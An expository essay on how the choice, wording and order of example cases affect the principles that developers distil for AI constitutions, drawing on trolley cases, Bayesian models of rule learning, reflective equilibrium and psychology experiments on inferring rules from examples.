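# How the choice and order of example cases shape the principles drawn up for AI systems

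## How principles for AI systems are drawn from cases

Developers write principles for how AI systems should behave, and use them to train a system, instruct it or judge its answers. Many people in the field call a written set of these principles a constitution. A principle is a general statement about how to act, such as "do not disclose personal information", and its writers want it to hold in situations that nobody has seen yet. A case is a concrete situation, usually with a verdict on what someone should do in it or which of two answers is better.

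Principles for AI systems are often drawn from cases. A team reviews a few hundred conversations in which a chatbot did well or badly, or a handful of dilemmas, and asks what general rule would account for the verdicts. Someone has to choose, word and order the cases. If a different selection, wording or order would have produced different principles, then the principles partly reflect how the team ran the exercise, as well as the participants' values.

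### What a constitution is for

In a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude, minimally defined a constitution as a description of an AI system's intended values and behaviour. Developers can give a model the text as instructions, but Carlsmith thinks it matters more as a tool for creating and grading training data. When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the text to write conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, write answers that fit it and rank possible answers. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on this material. The earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. The new one mostly explains the reasons behind them, because Anthropic came to believe that a model needs to understand its developers' reasons to judge well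 in new situations.

Developers also use these documents to judge models' answers. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) explain how OpenAI does this with its Model Spec. With help from language models, they wrote 596 short test conversations for 225 of its clauses. The model under test answers each one. A second model then receives the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance would mean in that situation, and scores the answer from 1 to 7. It scores each answer five times, and the answer passes if the median is 6 or 7.

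Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began the practice in *Constitutional AI*. They had a language model criticise and revise its own answers to harmful requests using about ten short principles, then trained a model on the revisions. Next, they had a model pick the better of two answers according to a principle and used those choices as the reward for more training, without any human labelling answers as harmful at either stage.

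### Principles first or cases first

Bai and colleagues chose their principles before the model evaluated any answers. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes a process in which people first write rules in ordinary language, and a model then applies a randomly drawn rule to each answer. The origin of the rules was not the main concern in 2022, when Bai and colleagues chose theirs in what they called a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way" and recommended that a larger set of stakeholders redo the work.

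Developers can also start from verdicts on cases. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares this to how a judge reads earlier decisions, looks for the pattern underlying them and extends it to the dispute at hand. Caputo's main example is a University of Washington project that collects cases together with the judgments of experts and the public, so that a model can reason from them as a lawyer reasons from precedent. *Case Repositories* (2023) presents such a collection as a complement to a constitution. A model can work from the cases directly, without written principles. But if developers want a short text that outsiders can read and dispute, someone has to draw principles from the cases. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) have a language model do this, using records of which of two answers people preferred.

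People tend to arrive at different principles depending on whether they start from prior commitments about what an AI might do or from experience with a particular model. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind general principles and the second contextual principles. Contextual principles capture nuances of tone and style that few people would think to write down in advance, but they also depend heavily on which requests happened to be in the sample and which model answered them. If a model already avoids vile answers, annotators see none to object to, so they rarely propose a rule against them.

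Bell and colleagues looked for this gap in existing data. They compared annotators' reasons for preferring one answer to another with statements about AI that people in a separate survey had written before they talked to any model. The annotators emphasized directness and correct answers, while the survey respondents mentioned tone, fairness and safety much more often. This difference is in the expected direction, but the two groups were answering different questions, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the sample of requests.

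A document can draw on both sources. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes principles that come with worked examples. These examples are placed near an important decision boundary and usually show a hard request with one compliant and one non-compliant answer. Many revisions respond to edge cases and failures that users or staff notice, and OpenAI considers good examples often central to a good revision. So the choice of cases may matter even when the writers believe they started from principles.

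### From two verdicts to a principle

People prepare cases and distil principles from them in six steps. They collect the cases, word them, put them in order, get verdicts on them, generalise from the verdicts and prune the candidate principles.

Two cases from moral philosophy show how principles are drawn from cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* takes them from Judith Thomson's 1985 work, which built on Philippa Foot's examples from 1967. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can save them by causing one other person's death. In Switch, the five cannot escape, and the bystander can turn a switch that diverts the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing someone onto the track in front of it.

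Suppose a team has collected only Switch, and most of the people it surveys think it permissible to turn the switch. The obvious generalisation is that one should act so that the fewest people die. If the team then adds Push, it finds that many people believe pushing would be wrong. The fewest-deaths rule cannot explain this, because the same numbers of people would live or die in both cases, so the team needs a principle that separates them.

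The doctrine of double effect is the classic candidate. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as an unintended and merely foreseen side effect of bringing about a good result, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result. Joseph Mangan's formulation of 1949 sets four conditions:

1. The act itself is good or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
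3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

In Switch the death of the one does nothing for the five, who would be just as safe if the other track were empty. In Push there is no rescue without the person on the track. (Strictly, it is the body that stops the trolley and not the death. Philosophers have found no agreed way to decide when a harm lies so close to the means that it counts as part of it.)

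Opposite verdicts on the pair therefore give the team a reason to propose the doctrine. Matching verdicts count against it, though how strongly depends on whether people approve of both acts or condemn both. If they approve of both, they approve of killing as a means, which contradicts any version of the doctrine that forbids such killing outright. A milder version, which only requires a stronger justification for harm as a means, is consistent with their verdicts, but there is no difference between the verdicts for it to explain. If they condemn both, their verdicts give the team no reason to propose the doctrine but are still consistent with it, since it permits harmful side effects only sometimes. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, accepted double effect and denied that it gives anyone permission to divert the trolley. Specialists also disagree about Switch. Thomson argued in 2008, against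 her earlier work, that the bystander would be wrong to turn the switch.

With two cases, changing one verdict is enough to add or remove a principle. In a set of two hundred, a single verdict would usually matter less, but a principle that rests on three or four cases would be almost as sensitive to a change in one of them.

Generalising can go wrong even when the verdicts are firm. Carlsmith warned in the Yale talk that attempts to turn moral common sense into a system of rules often fail, and that people who follow the resulting rules can do worse than those who rely on intuition. A principle drawn from one case may also not fit another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether engineers could treat Switch as a precedent for self-driving cars. The bystander in Switch has no special duty towards anyone on the tracks, but it is an open question what a car owes its passengers,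 other drivers and people on the pavement.

In the last step, pruning, the team merges duplicates and drops principles that fit the verdicts badly or have low coverage, meaning that they apply to only a small share of the cases. Findeis and colleagues, for instance, by default discard any principle relevant to less than a tenth of the data. This sensibly guards against overly specific principles, but it also means that whether double effect survives can depend on how many trolley-like cases the team collected at the start. If most of the cases were ordinary customer questions, the team would drop the doctrine, however well it fitted the few cases it covered.

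### Selection, order and framing effects

A selection effect is a change in the principles that comes from which cases the team included. For example, the team moves from fewest deaths to double effect once it adds Push to Switch. An order effect is a change in verdicts or principles that comes from the order in which people saw the same cases. A group that begins with Push might judge Switch more harshly than a group that begins with Switch. A framing effect comes from differences in wording that leave the relevant facts of the case the same, such as when one description of an act mentions the five who will live and another mentions the one who will die.

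The choice of cases can properly affect a principle. In Push, unlike Switch, a person's death is part of the rescue, so a team that revises its rule after considering Push has learned something about its own values. The order of the cases normally adds no such information, because two similar groups that have judged both cases have the same evidence, whichever case came first. If only one group writes double effect into its principles, the cases themselves do not explain the difference. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* cites six studies that report such sensitivity to order in moral intuitions, and treats it as a serious worry for moral philosophy because order is irrelevant to whether an act is permissible.

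In *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, Horne and Livengood (2017) criticize the argument that intuitive judgments are unreliable because order influences them. They argue that its central principle is false on one reading and, on the other, depends on order effects for which the evidence is weak. The second reading would also imply that deliberation, testimony, memory and perception are unreliable, since all of them are sensitive to order in the same sense.

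Their objection is fair against a blanket rule. A person who sees Push may notice a feature of Switch that they had overlooked, in which case their harsher verdict on Switch is considered. A team can partly check for this by letting everyone revise earlier verdicts after seeing all the cases. If the groups then converge, the order may only have affected when people noticed the feature, though some people will revise merely to look consistent. If the groups still differ, it is hard to see what reason could justify the difference.

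Another difficulty with framing effects is that somebody has to decide which facts are relevant. A person who thinks that bodily contact matters morally could read "pushes him onto the track" and "causes him to fall onto the track" as two different acts, rather than two wordings of one act. For that person, replacing one phrase with the other would change the case.

The changes that ought to trouble anyone are those caused by skew, which is a selection, order or framing effect that the people responsible for the principles would not accept as a reason for the change. Most teams would accept "we considered Push and realised that numbers are not everything" as a reason, but hardly any would accept "we happened to show Push before lunch". Selection effects can also be skew. If a constitution lacks a rule against dangerous advice only because the sampled conversations came from a model that never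 gave any, few developers would accept that as a reason for the omission.

This definition makes skew relative to somebody's standards, so two organisations could disagree about whether the same shift counts as skew. That is a real drawback, but the alternative is to decide beforehand which features of a case truly matter, and a team that could do that would need the cases much less.

### Verdicts, wording and behaviour

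The choice and order of example cases can affect the verdicts on those cases, the wording of the principles, and the behaviour that the principles produce in an AI system. An effect on one does not establish an effect on the others. For example, people who judge Switch more harshly after Push might still write the same rule as everyone else and treat Switch as an exception to it.

A constitution's wording is also only loosely linked to a model's behaviour. Bell and colleagues derived one constitution from people's preferences alone and another from their stated reasons and values. Survey participants strongly preferred the second. When the researchers aligned a model to each, the two models differed little on standard benchmarks, but in a qualitative comparison the model with the preferred constitution put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

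A small change in wording can make a principle work better for choosing between answers but worse for training a model. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose between two answers according to principles worded positively, such as "choose the response that is most reliable", or negatively, such as "least unreliable". Its choices matched human preferences better under the positive wordings. But the models they trained on a constitution followed the negatively worded principles well and struggled with the positive ones.

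Models' behaviour also varies when the text stays the same. Guo and Wolfe measured compliance with the Model Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Part of the gap arises because the document changed after GPT-4o was trained. OpenAI gives other reasons why its models depart from the text: training can lag behind a revision, accidentally teach the wrong thing, or produce right answers for reasons that fail elsewhere, and it can never cover every situation. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* similarly warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals.

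Vague principles make a model's behaviour harder to predict from their text. Caputo discusses an experiment in which Anthropic researchers replaced a detailed constitution with little more than an instruction to do what is good for humanity. The resulting model behaved fairly well, but it had to fill in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, in ways that are hard to discern before observing the model in use. If a team's choice of cases leads it to a vaguer principle, the model's earlier training may shape its behaviour more than the cases do.

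## Why the same cases can support different principles

Opposite verdicts on Switch and Push rule out the fewest-deaths rule, but they fit the cruder rule "divert trolleys if you must, but never push anyone" as well as double effect. A longer list of cases would eliminate more candidate principles, but no finite list can reduce them to one.

Any rule that agrees with every verdict collected so far can be changed to give the opposite answer in a situation nobody has judged, and the new rule will fit those verdicts equally well. If ten yes-or-no situations remain unjudged, there are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to fill them in, all compatible with the evidence. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for learning in general, where infinitely many hypotheses could explain a learner's data and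 a person can plausibly consider only a few.

Nobody would take most of those 1,024 rules seriously. "Turn the switch, except on Tuesdays" fits the verdict on Switch, but a team would reject it without asking for another case. So people must also be relying on their expectations about which principles are plausible, and on assumptions, often unnoticed, about how the cases were gathered. Two teams that differ in either respect can reasonably write different principles from the same verdicts.

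### Prior expectations

Researchers who model learning often represent both with Bayes' rule. Before seeing any cases, the learner gives each candidate rule a prior probability. The likelihood of a rule is the probability of getting these particular cases if that rule were the right one. The learner multiplies the two and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives each rule's posterior probability. With only two rules it is easier to work in odds:

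posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a team is choosing between a narrow rule, "do not cause X", and a wide rule, "do not cause or allow X", where X is some harm such as a leak of private data. One common way to set the rules' priors is to favour simplicity. In Piriyakulkij and colleagues' model of how people learn number concepts, the prior falls exponentially with the number of words in a description, so each extra word divides it by about 2.7. The narrow rule has four words and the wide rule six, which would give the narrow rule a prior of about 88%. But the team could also phrase the wide rule as "prevent X", which has only two words, and the narrow rule's prior would then be about 12%.

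A preference for simple principles is partly a preference for whatever the drafters' language can express briefly, so people with different vocabularies may find different principles simple. The prior could also come from moral views. A team that considers a system nearly as much at fault for standing by during a leak as for leaking might give the narrow rule a prior probability of only 25%.

### The size principle

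Suppose the narrow rule forbids four kinds of situation, all of them ways of causing X. The wide rule forbids the same four and four more in which the system lets X happen. Someone draws three examples at random from what the correct rule forbids, with each kind equally likely, and all three are cases of causing X.

If the narrow rule is correct, each of these cases had a probability of 1/4, so the three together had a probability of 1/64. If the wide rule is correct, each had a probability of 1/8, and the three together 1/512. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule. The team's prior of 25% for the narrow rule means odds of 1 to 3, and multiplying by 8 gives 8 to 3, or a probability of 8/11, about 73%. The team now thinks the narrow rule is more likely than the wide one, although no case contradicted the wide rule.

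This is called the size principle. Among rules that fit all the examples, the narrowest gains the most support, because if a wider rule were the right one, it would be a coincidence that every example also fit the narrow one. If the narrow rule covers |n| kinds of situation and the wide rule |w|, then k random examples that fit both multiply the odds in favor of the narrow rule by (|w|/|n|)^k, so the preference grows quickly as examples are added. In the example, one case would have raised the probability of the narrow rule from 25% to 40%, and six would have raised it to 96%.

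*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the principle with the numbers 2 and 8, which favour "powers of two" over "even numbers". Up to 100 there are 50 even numbers but at most seven powers of two, so the two examples favour the powers by more than fifty to one. Many people would consider "even numbers" more likely to begin with, which would offset some of this.

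The philosopher Shaun Nichols uses the size principle to explain where some moral distinctions come from (May, 2023, *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*). Children mostly hear that they should not steal or break promises, and seldom that they should stop others from doing so. Their own promise-breakings are a subset of all promise-breakings, so it is rational for them to infer a rule against doing these things but not against allowing them. Nichols explains double effect the same way. The harms people cause intentionally are a subset of the harms they foresee, so a child who has seen only intentional harms condemned should infer the narrower prohibition. If Nichols is right, people's opposite verdicts on Switch and Push may partly reflect which examples they encountered as children.

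May finds much of this convincing but points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. A theory of moral learning also has to explain the wide rules that cover them. May also objects that the child's evidence is mainly what parents or society regard as a violation, which is not necessarily a good guide to ethics. Similarly, the size principle can at best help a team distilling principles find the rule behind the verdicts it was given, and that rule could still be a bad one.

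The 8 to 1 likelihood ratio also assumes that every kind of violation is equally common. If nine in ten violations of the wide rule are cases of causing, then three such cases are hardly surprising even if the wide rule is correct. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.4, and the probability of the narrow rule rises from 25% to 31%.

### Random samples and curated sets

The more serious assumption is that the cases are a random sample. Suppose a curator looked only for cases in which a system caused X. Each case the curator found then had a probability of 1/4 under both the narrow and the wide rule, because cases of allowing X could not have entered the set. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability of the narrow rule stays at 25%. The three cases still support a prohibition on causing X, but they don't help the team choose between the two rules.

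*Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019) turns this into a general model. It adds a function S to Bayes' rule that equals 1 for observations that could have entered the sample and 0 for those that the selection process excluded. The learner then treats the data as a random draw from the cases that the rule covers and the selection process allows. In the paper's example, explorers on an island find twenty small birds, all with "plaxium blood". If the explorers had time to examine only small birds, other animals are absent from the sample because of the time limit. If they kept only animals that tested positive for plaxium, the absence of large birds and mammals suggests that those animals do not have it. The twenty birds are the same in both versions, but in four experiments people generalised more narrowly when told the second.

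Reading a curated set as if it were a random sample introduces skew. In the worked example, this mistake raises the narrow rule from 25% to 73%, entirely because of where the curator looked. Few teams would let an AI system stand by while X happens just because their curator searched only for cases of causing X. The mistake would be easy to make with a log of harmful chatbot answers. Such a log contains dangerous things the chatbot wrote but will tend to miss the warnings it failed to give, since omissions are harder to spot and flag. A reader who took the log for a fair sample of everything that can go wrong might write a rule against dangerous advice and none about failing to warn.

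A team can also make the opposite mistake. If it treats a random sample as curated, it will stay at 25% when it should have moved to 73%.

Most real collections are probably somewhere in between. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, give the example of someone who wants to know how strong beer is and tries four Australian ones, each at about 4.5% alcohol. If these were independent draws from all the world's beers, they would be good evidence that no beer is much stronger. But two of the four are the same brand, and bars in one country tend to serve similar things, so the drinker should not be astonished by a Belgian beer at 8.5%. Navarro and colleagues let θ stand for the probability that an observation is a true random draw from the category. With probability 1 − θ, it has no bearing on how far the category extends. Each observation that fits a rule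 then has the probability

θ/|h| + (1 − θ)/|X|

where |h| is the number of situations the rule covers and |X| is the number of all possible situations. If |X| is 16 and θ is one half, the three cases of causing favour the narrow rule by about 4.6 to 1, and its probability rises to 61%. The same idea covers duplicates. If all three cases are retellings of one incident, the team should count them as a single case and stop at 40%.

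A team needs a record of how its cases were gathered, and even a late record can be useful. In *Changing your mind about the data*, Hayes, Pham and colleagues (2024) found that people who were first given the wrong account of how a sample was selected could revise their inferences after hearing the right one.

A more direct remedy is to add a case of allowing X and ask people for a verdict on it. Forbidding it rules out the narrow rule, and permitting it rules out the wide one. This works however the team gathered the other cases, provided that the verdict is reliable. If one verdict in a hundred is wrong, the new case multiplies the odds in favor of the rule it supports by 99, which doesn't settle the matter but is far more than the three original cases could do. This remedy does require someone to think of the missing case.

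### Does the order of the cases matter?

The order of the cases usually does not affect what an ideal learner concludes. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each case, and a product does not depend on the order of its factors. In the worked example, the narrow rule ends with a probability of 73% whichever of the three violations comes first. This argument assumes that the learner considers the cases exchangeable, meaning that any other order would have been just as probable. Sometimes they are not. If public attitudes have changed over ten years and the cases are in date order, the recent ones deserve more weight. If a teacher has put the most typical case first, its position is also informative.

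People often show order effects anyway. In *Exploring the Influence of Particle Filter Parameters on Order Effects*, Abbott and Griffiths (2011) tried to explain two experiments in which people saw whether someone had eaten a plant and whether an allergic reaction followed. Half of the 80 trials suggested that the plant caused the reaction and half that it prevented it, so overall there was no relationship. People rated the relationship on a scale from −100 for prevention to 100 for causation. In one experiment, they gave a single rating at the end and leaned towards the half they had seen first, averaging about 18 when the causal half came first and −6 when the preventive half did. In the other, they gave a rating after every ten trials and leaned strongly towards the half they had seen last, averaging 58 when the causal half came last and −23 when the preventive half did.

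Abbott and Griffiths reproduced both patterns with a particle filter, a method for approximating Bayes' rule with limited memory. The simulated learner keeps a small number of hypotheses and reweights them after each observation by how well they fit it. It sometimes resamples, discarding hypotheses with low weight and copying those with high weight. A discarded hypothesis is no longer available, even if later observations would have favoured it. When the learner resampled after every trial, the early trials dominated. When it also varied the surviving hypotheses after resampling, the later trials dominated. Without resampling, the order made no difference to the final estimate.

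The plant experiments concern causes, not principles, but they suggest that the point at which a team asks for conclusions may matter as much as the order of the cases. A workshop that drafts a principle after every ten cases could favour the last cases, while one that drafts only at the end could favour the first.

Number concepts are closer to principles, because people have to find a rule that covers the examples. Piriyakulkij and colleagues modelled a 2017 experiment in which people saw numbers one at a time and predicted which other numbers up to 100 belonged to the same concept. Two groups saw the same seven numbers in different orders. One group saw 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39. After the first three numbers they inferred something like "numbers around 30", and they kept to it even though the next four were all multiples of 3. The other group saw 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39. They settled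 on multiples of 3 and ignored the 31 when it came.

The examples reasonably supported both groups' rules. "Numbers from 21 to 39" covers all seven examples, and "multiples of 3" is a neat rule with one exception. The order of the examples decided which rule people kept, and the effect was stronger when they also had to memorise three unrelated numbers. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced the effect with a particle filter in which a language model proposes and revises the hypotheses, and they imitated the memory load by cutting the number of hypotheses from 70 to 20.

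People may keep far fewer hypotheses in mind. Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, found that a particle filter with a single particle describes quite well how people sort objects into categories. A committee that reads cases one by one and keeps amending a single draft also works with one hypothesis at a time. It could instead keep several rival drafts until it has read every case.

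### Order dependence without forgetting

Order can also affect the result when nobody forgets anything. Suppose a team goes through a list of candidate rules and adds each one to the constitution only if it overlaps no rule already there. This is a natural way to avoid duplicates. Let the candidates be:

- a: do not recommend doses of prescription drugs
- b: do not give medical advice
- c: do not tell users to stop a treatment

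Rule b overlaps both a and c, but a and c do not overlap. In the order a, b, c, the team accepts a, rejects b and accepts c, so the constitution contains {a, c}. In the order b, a, c, it accepts b and rejects the others, which gives {b}. Of the six possible orders, four give {a, c} and two give {b}. A chatbot may explain what a rash could be if it follows {a, c}, but not if it follows {b}.

Automated systems that merge similar rules one at a time can have the same weakness. A team can fix this by collecting all the candidate rules before choosing any, then comparing whole sets by a stated criterion, such as how many of the cases they account for. Two sets may still tie, but the team will know that it had a choice.

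### Reflective equilibrium

The main philosophical reply to these worries is that people can revise the principles they first draw. In reflective equilibrium, a method that Nelson Goodman described in 1955 and John Rawls later named, a person looks for principles that account for their judgments about a subject. Where the two conflict, the person may revise either one, and continues until they fit together. May gives the example of the many Americans who disapproved of gay relationships, learned that a child or friend was gay, and gave up their general disapproval because they could not respect that relationship while condemning others like it. If people keep adjusting in this way, an unlucky first case or a misleading order may matter less and less.

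Whether it does was hard to test while the method remained a metaphor. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a formal model of it. A topic is a fixed pool of sentences together with the logical relations between them. A person has commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. Three measures determine how good this combination is:

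- account: how closely the commitments match what follows from the theory
- systematicity: how much follows from how few principles
- faithfulness: how far the person has kept their initial commitments

The overall score is a weighted sum of the three. The person picks the theory that scores best given their commitments, then the commitments that score best given the theory, and repeats until neither changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops, because the score never falls and there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

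The proof does not show that everyone reaches the same end point. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, examined this with simulations. One set of runs used 13,000 randomly generated topics and two random sets of initial commitments for each. Reflective equilibrium did not lead to a unique result. Even a single starting point can lead to several end points, because two revisions sometimes score equally well and the model then picks one at random. But the process did increase agreement, and Freivogel concludes that it allows several justified positions, though not just any position.

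Freivogel gave faithfulness a weight of only 0.10, against 0.55 for account and 0.35 for systematicity, after searching for weights that would let the process reach a full equilibrium. With a low weight on faithfulness, abandoning one's initial verdicts counts little against the result, which probably helps people who start far apart end up closer together. Critics such as Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath expect differences between starting points to survive.

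Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, got a less hopeful result with a different model. Every member of their simulated communities was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but the communities had surprising difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria. The two findings are compatible, since people can move closer together and still end up at many different equilibria. They suggest that reflection may reduce the influence of a team's starting verdicts on the principles it writes, but that reaching an equilibrium does not prove the influence has gone.

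These models are also more informative about the order of cases than about their selection. Someone who follows Beisbart and colleagues' procedure considers all their commitments at once, so the order of the cases can matter only by changing the initial verdicts. But the pool of sentences stays fixed throughout. Freivogel illustrates the model with a pool that contains three verdicts: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, the bystander in Switch may turn the switch, and the bystander in Push must not push. The only general principle in the pool is that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. Someone who starts from all three verdicts ends up adopting this principle and giving up the verdict on Switch. Double effect would have accounted for all three verdicts, but it was not in the pool.

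## Experiments in which people infer a rule from examples

If the size principle describes how people learn, changing the examples should change the rule they infer, even when no example contradicts the old one. Psychologists have tested this by making up a rule, showing people a few violations of it and asking what else it forbids. Many of the rules are about things nobody feels strongly about, such as ribbons or barns. This keeps participants' moral views from influencing their answers, but it also makes the results harder to apply to rules about deception or medical advice.

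### Causing and allowing

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) used the size principle to explain why people distinguish between causing an outcome and allowing it. Others had attributed such moral distinctions to emotional reactions or an innate moral grammar.

A commentary on the paper, *Learning social rules* (2016), describes the experiments. Participants learned a rule from sample violations in which someone's action caused a certain outcome, then judged new cases. They extended the rule to other actions that caused similar outcomes, but they applied it to failures to prevent an outcome only if the training examples had included such failures.

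In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017), Ayars and Nichols report that participants in the earlier study inferred an act-based rule, one that forbids intentionally producing an outcome but not allowing it, from a single violation. The size principle alone cannot easily explain this. If a wider rule that also forbids allowing the outcome covers twice as many kinds of situation, one example only doubles the odds in favour of the act-based rule. Participants probably expected an act-based rule before they saw any example.

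### Expectations about rules in general

Ayars and Nichols suggest that people acquire this expectation because most of the rules they learn are act-based, though it could be innate. They call it an overhypothesis, Nelson Goodman's term for a learned expectation about what a whole class of things is like. In Goodman's example, someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each bag holds only one colour. If they then draw a blue marble from a new bag, they will expect the rest to be blue. They could not have predicted blue from the earlier bags, but they had learned that all the marbles in a bag share a colour.

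In the first study, participants learned either three act-based rules, which forbade only causing an outcome, or three consequence-based rules, which also forbade allowing it. Everyone then learned a new rule. Those who had started with consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing its outcome. In the second study, learning three consequence-based rules first had a stronger effect than learning one. In the third, participants read examples of laws before learning a new rule. Some laws applied only to deliberate acts, and others imposed strict liability, which holds people responsible even for accidents. Participants who had read the strict liability laws were more likely to think that the new rule covered accidents.

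A simple calculation shows how an overhypothesis might change. Suppose someone's past experience amounts to twenty rules, two of them consequence-based, and they expect new rules to follow the same proportions. They would give the next rule a 10% chance of being consequence-based. That would rise to 3 in 21, or 14%, after they learned one more such rule, and to 5 in 23, or 22%, after three. Someone whose experience amounted to only two rules, one of each type, would go from 50% to 67% after one and 80% after three. Early rules should therefore matter most in an unfamiliar area, where people have few others to compare them with.

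The studies support the idea that people can learn to expect act-based rules, though an innate preference for them might also weaken after a few contrary examples. Either way, early rules can shape how people read later ones. If a committee's first three rules all concern things an AI system must not do, and the next cases leave open whether the system must also prevent something, the committee may adopt the narrower reading without discussing the alternative.

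This is a selection effect that carries over from one rule to the next. It resembles an order effect, but Ayars and Nichols did not test order, because their groups learned different rules at the start. Whether people would interpret the same set of rules differently in a different order depends on whether they go back to the rules they have already settled.

### Whom a rule covers

Examples also influence whom people think a rule applies to. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and labelled each "This is against the rule." Participants judged whether other individuals, including a ribbon-wearer from the other group and a visitor called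 a Zorg, were breaking the rule. They also wrote what they thought the rule was, then repeated the task with another item of clothing, such as a hat.

The researchers varied the share of the island's population that belonged to the violators' group. The size principle predicts that when this group is small, people will more strongly favour a parochial rule, which binds only the group's members.

| Violators' group as share of island | Applied rule to other group | Applied rule to visitor | Wrote an inclusive rule | Unbiased learner's probability for the inclusive rule |
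|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 42% | 30% | under 1% |
| 50% | 39% | 48% | 33% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 53% | 50% | 29% |
| 100% | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |

The written answers are especially relevant to constitutions, because they are principles in the participants' own words. In the 80% condition, half of the participants who stated a rule wrote an inclusive one, such as "No hats allowed", compared with 30% in the 20% condition. Participants in both conditions saw the same number of violations, and nothing they saw contradicted either rule.

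The effect was much smaller than the size principle predicts. The last column of the table gives the predictions for a learner with no initial preference between the two rules. In the 20% condition, the four violations favour the parochial rule by 5^4, or 625, to 1, yet more than a quarter of participants still applied the rule to the other group. Partington and colleagues conclude that people are biased towards inclusive rules. They suggest that people may have an overhypothesis that norms apply broadly, or may give the inclusive rule extra weight whenever it fits the evidence.

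In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (2020), Partington, Nichols and Kushnir had already tried to estimate how strong such a bias would have to be. They simulated learners whose initial odds in favour of the inclusive rule ranged from 2 to 1 up to 200 to 1. Even the most biased learner preferred the parochial rule when the violators' group made up less than a quarter of the island.

But no single starting bias fits the results well. A learner would need initial odds of about 240 to 1 to reach 28% in the 20% condition, but only about 2 to 1 to reach 48% in the 80% condition. Participants may also have doubted that the four violators were a random sample, a kind of doubt that Navarro and colleagues' θ measures. A learner with no initial bias who thought each violation had only a one in fifteen chance of being a random draw would reach 28%, 44% and 48% in the first three conditions, close to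 the 28%, 39% and 48% that Partington and colleagues found. But this learner would reach only 50% on the island with a single group, where participants reached 71%, so participants probably also had some bias towards inclusive rules.

Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children aged 5 to 8, in the 20% and 80% conditions only. Among 7- and 8-year-olds, 33% of the usable responses were fully parochial when the violators came from the minority and 18% when they came from the majority. The 5- and 6-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone in both conditions. However, when the children explained the rule in their own words, they gave inclusive rules more often in the 80% condition (62%) than in the 20% condition (48%). The researchers discarded 22% of the children's trials because the child did not apply the rule even to another member of the violators' group.

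*Rational learners and metaethics*, by Ayars and Nichols, reports several experiments in which people used consensus as evidence about whether a claim is universally true or only relatively true. Drafters who see that 95% of a panel condemned one act and 60% condemned another may therefore write an unqualified principle for the first and a qualified one for the second. That would be sensible if the panel resembled the people the system will serve, but much less so if the panel came from a single country.

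### Permissions and prohibitions

A list of rules leaves most actions unmentioned, so readers have to decide whether those actions are allowed. In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus use the term "closure principles" for the assumptions that settle this question. Natural liberty permits whatever the rules do not forbid, while residual prohibition forbids whatever they do not permit. *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, by Gaus and Nichols, reports a series of learning experiments which found that people who learn prohibitions tend to infer natural liberty, and people who learn permissions tend to infer residual prohibition.

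Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated one of these experiments with 80 adults. Participants read about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice that contained exactly two rules. Half read rules that allowed mice to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and half read rules that forbade these visits. Everyone then rated whether a mouse could visit the green barn, which neither rule mentioned, from 1 ("not permissible") to 6 ("permissible"). The average rating was 1.93 after the two permissions and 5.74 after the two prohibitions.

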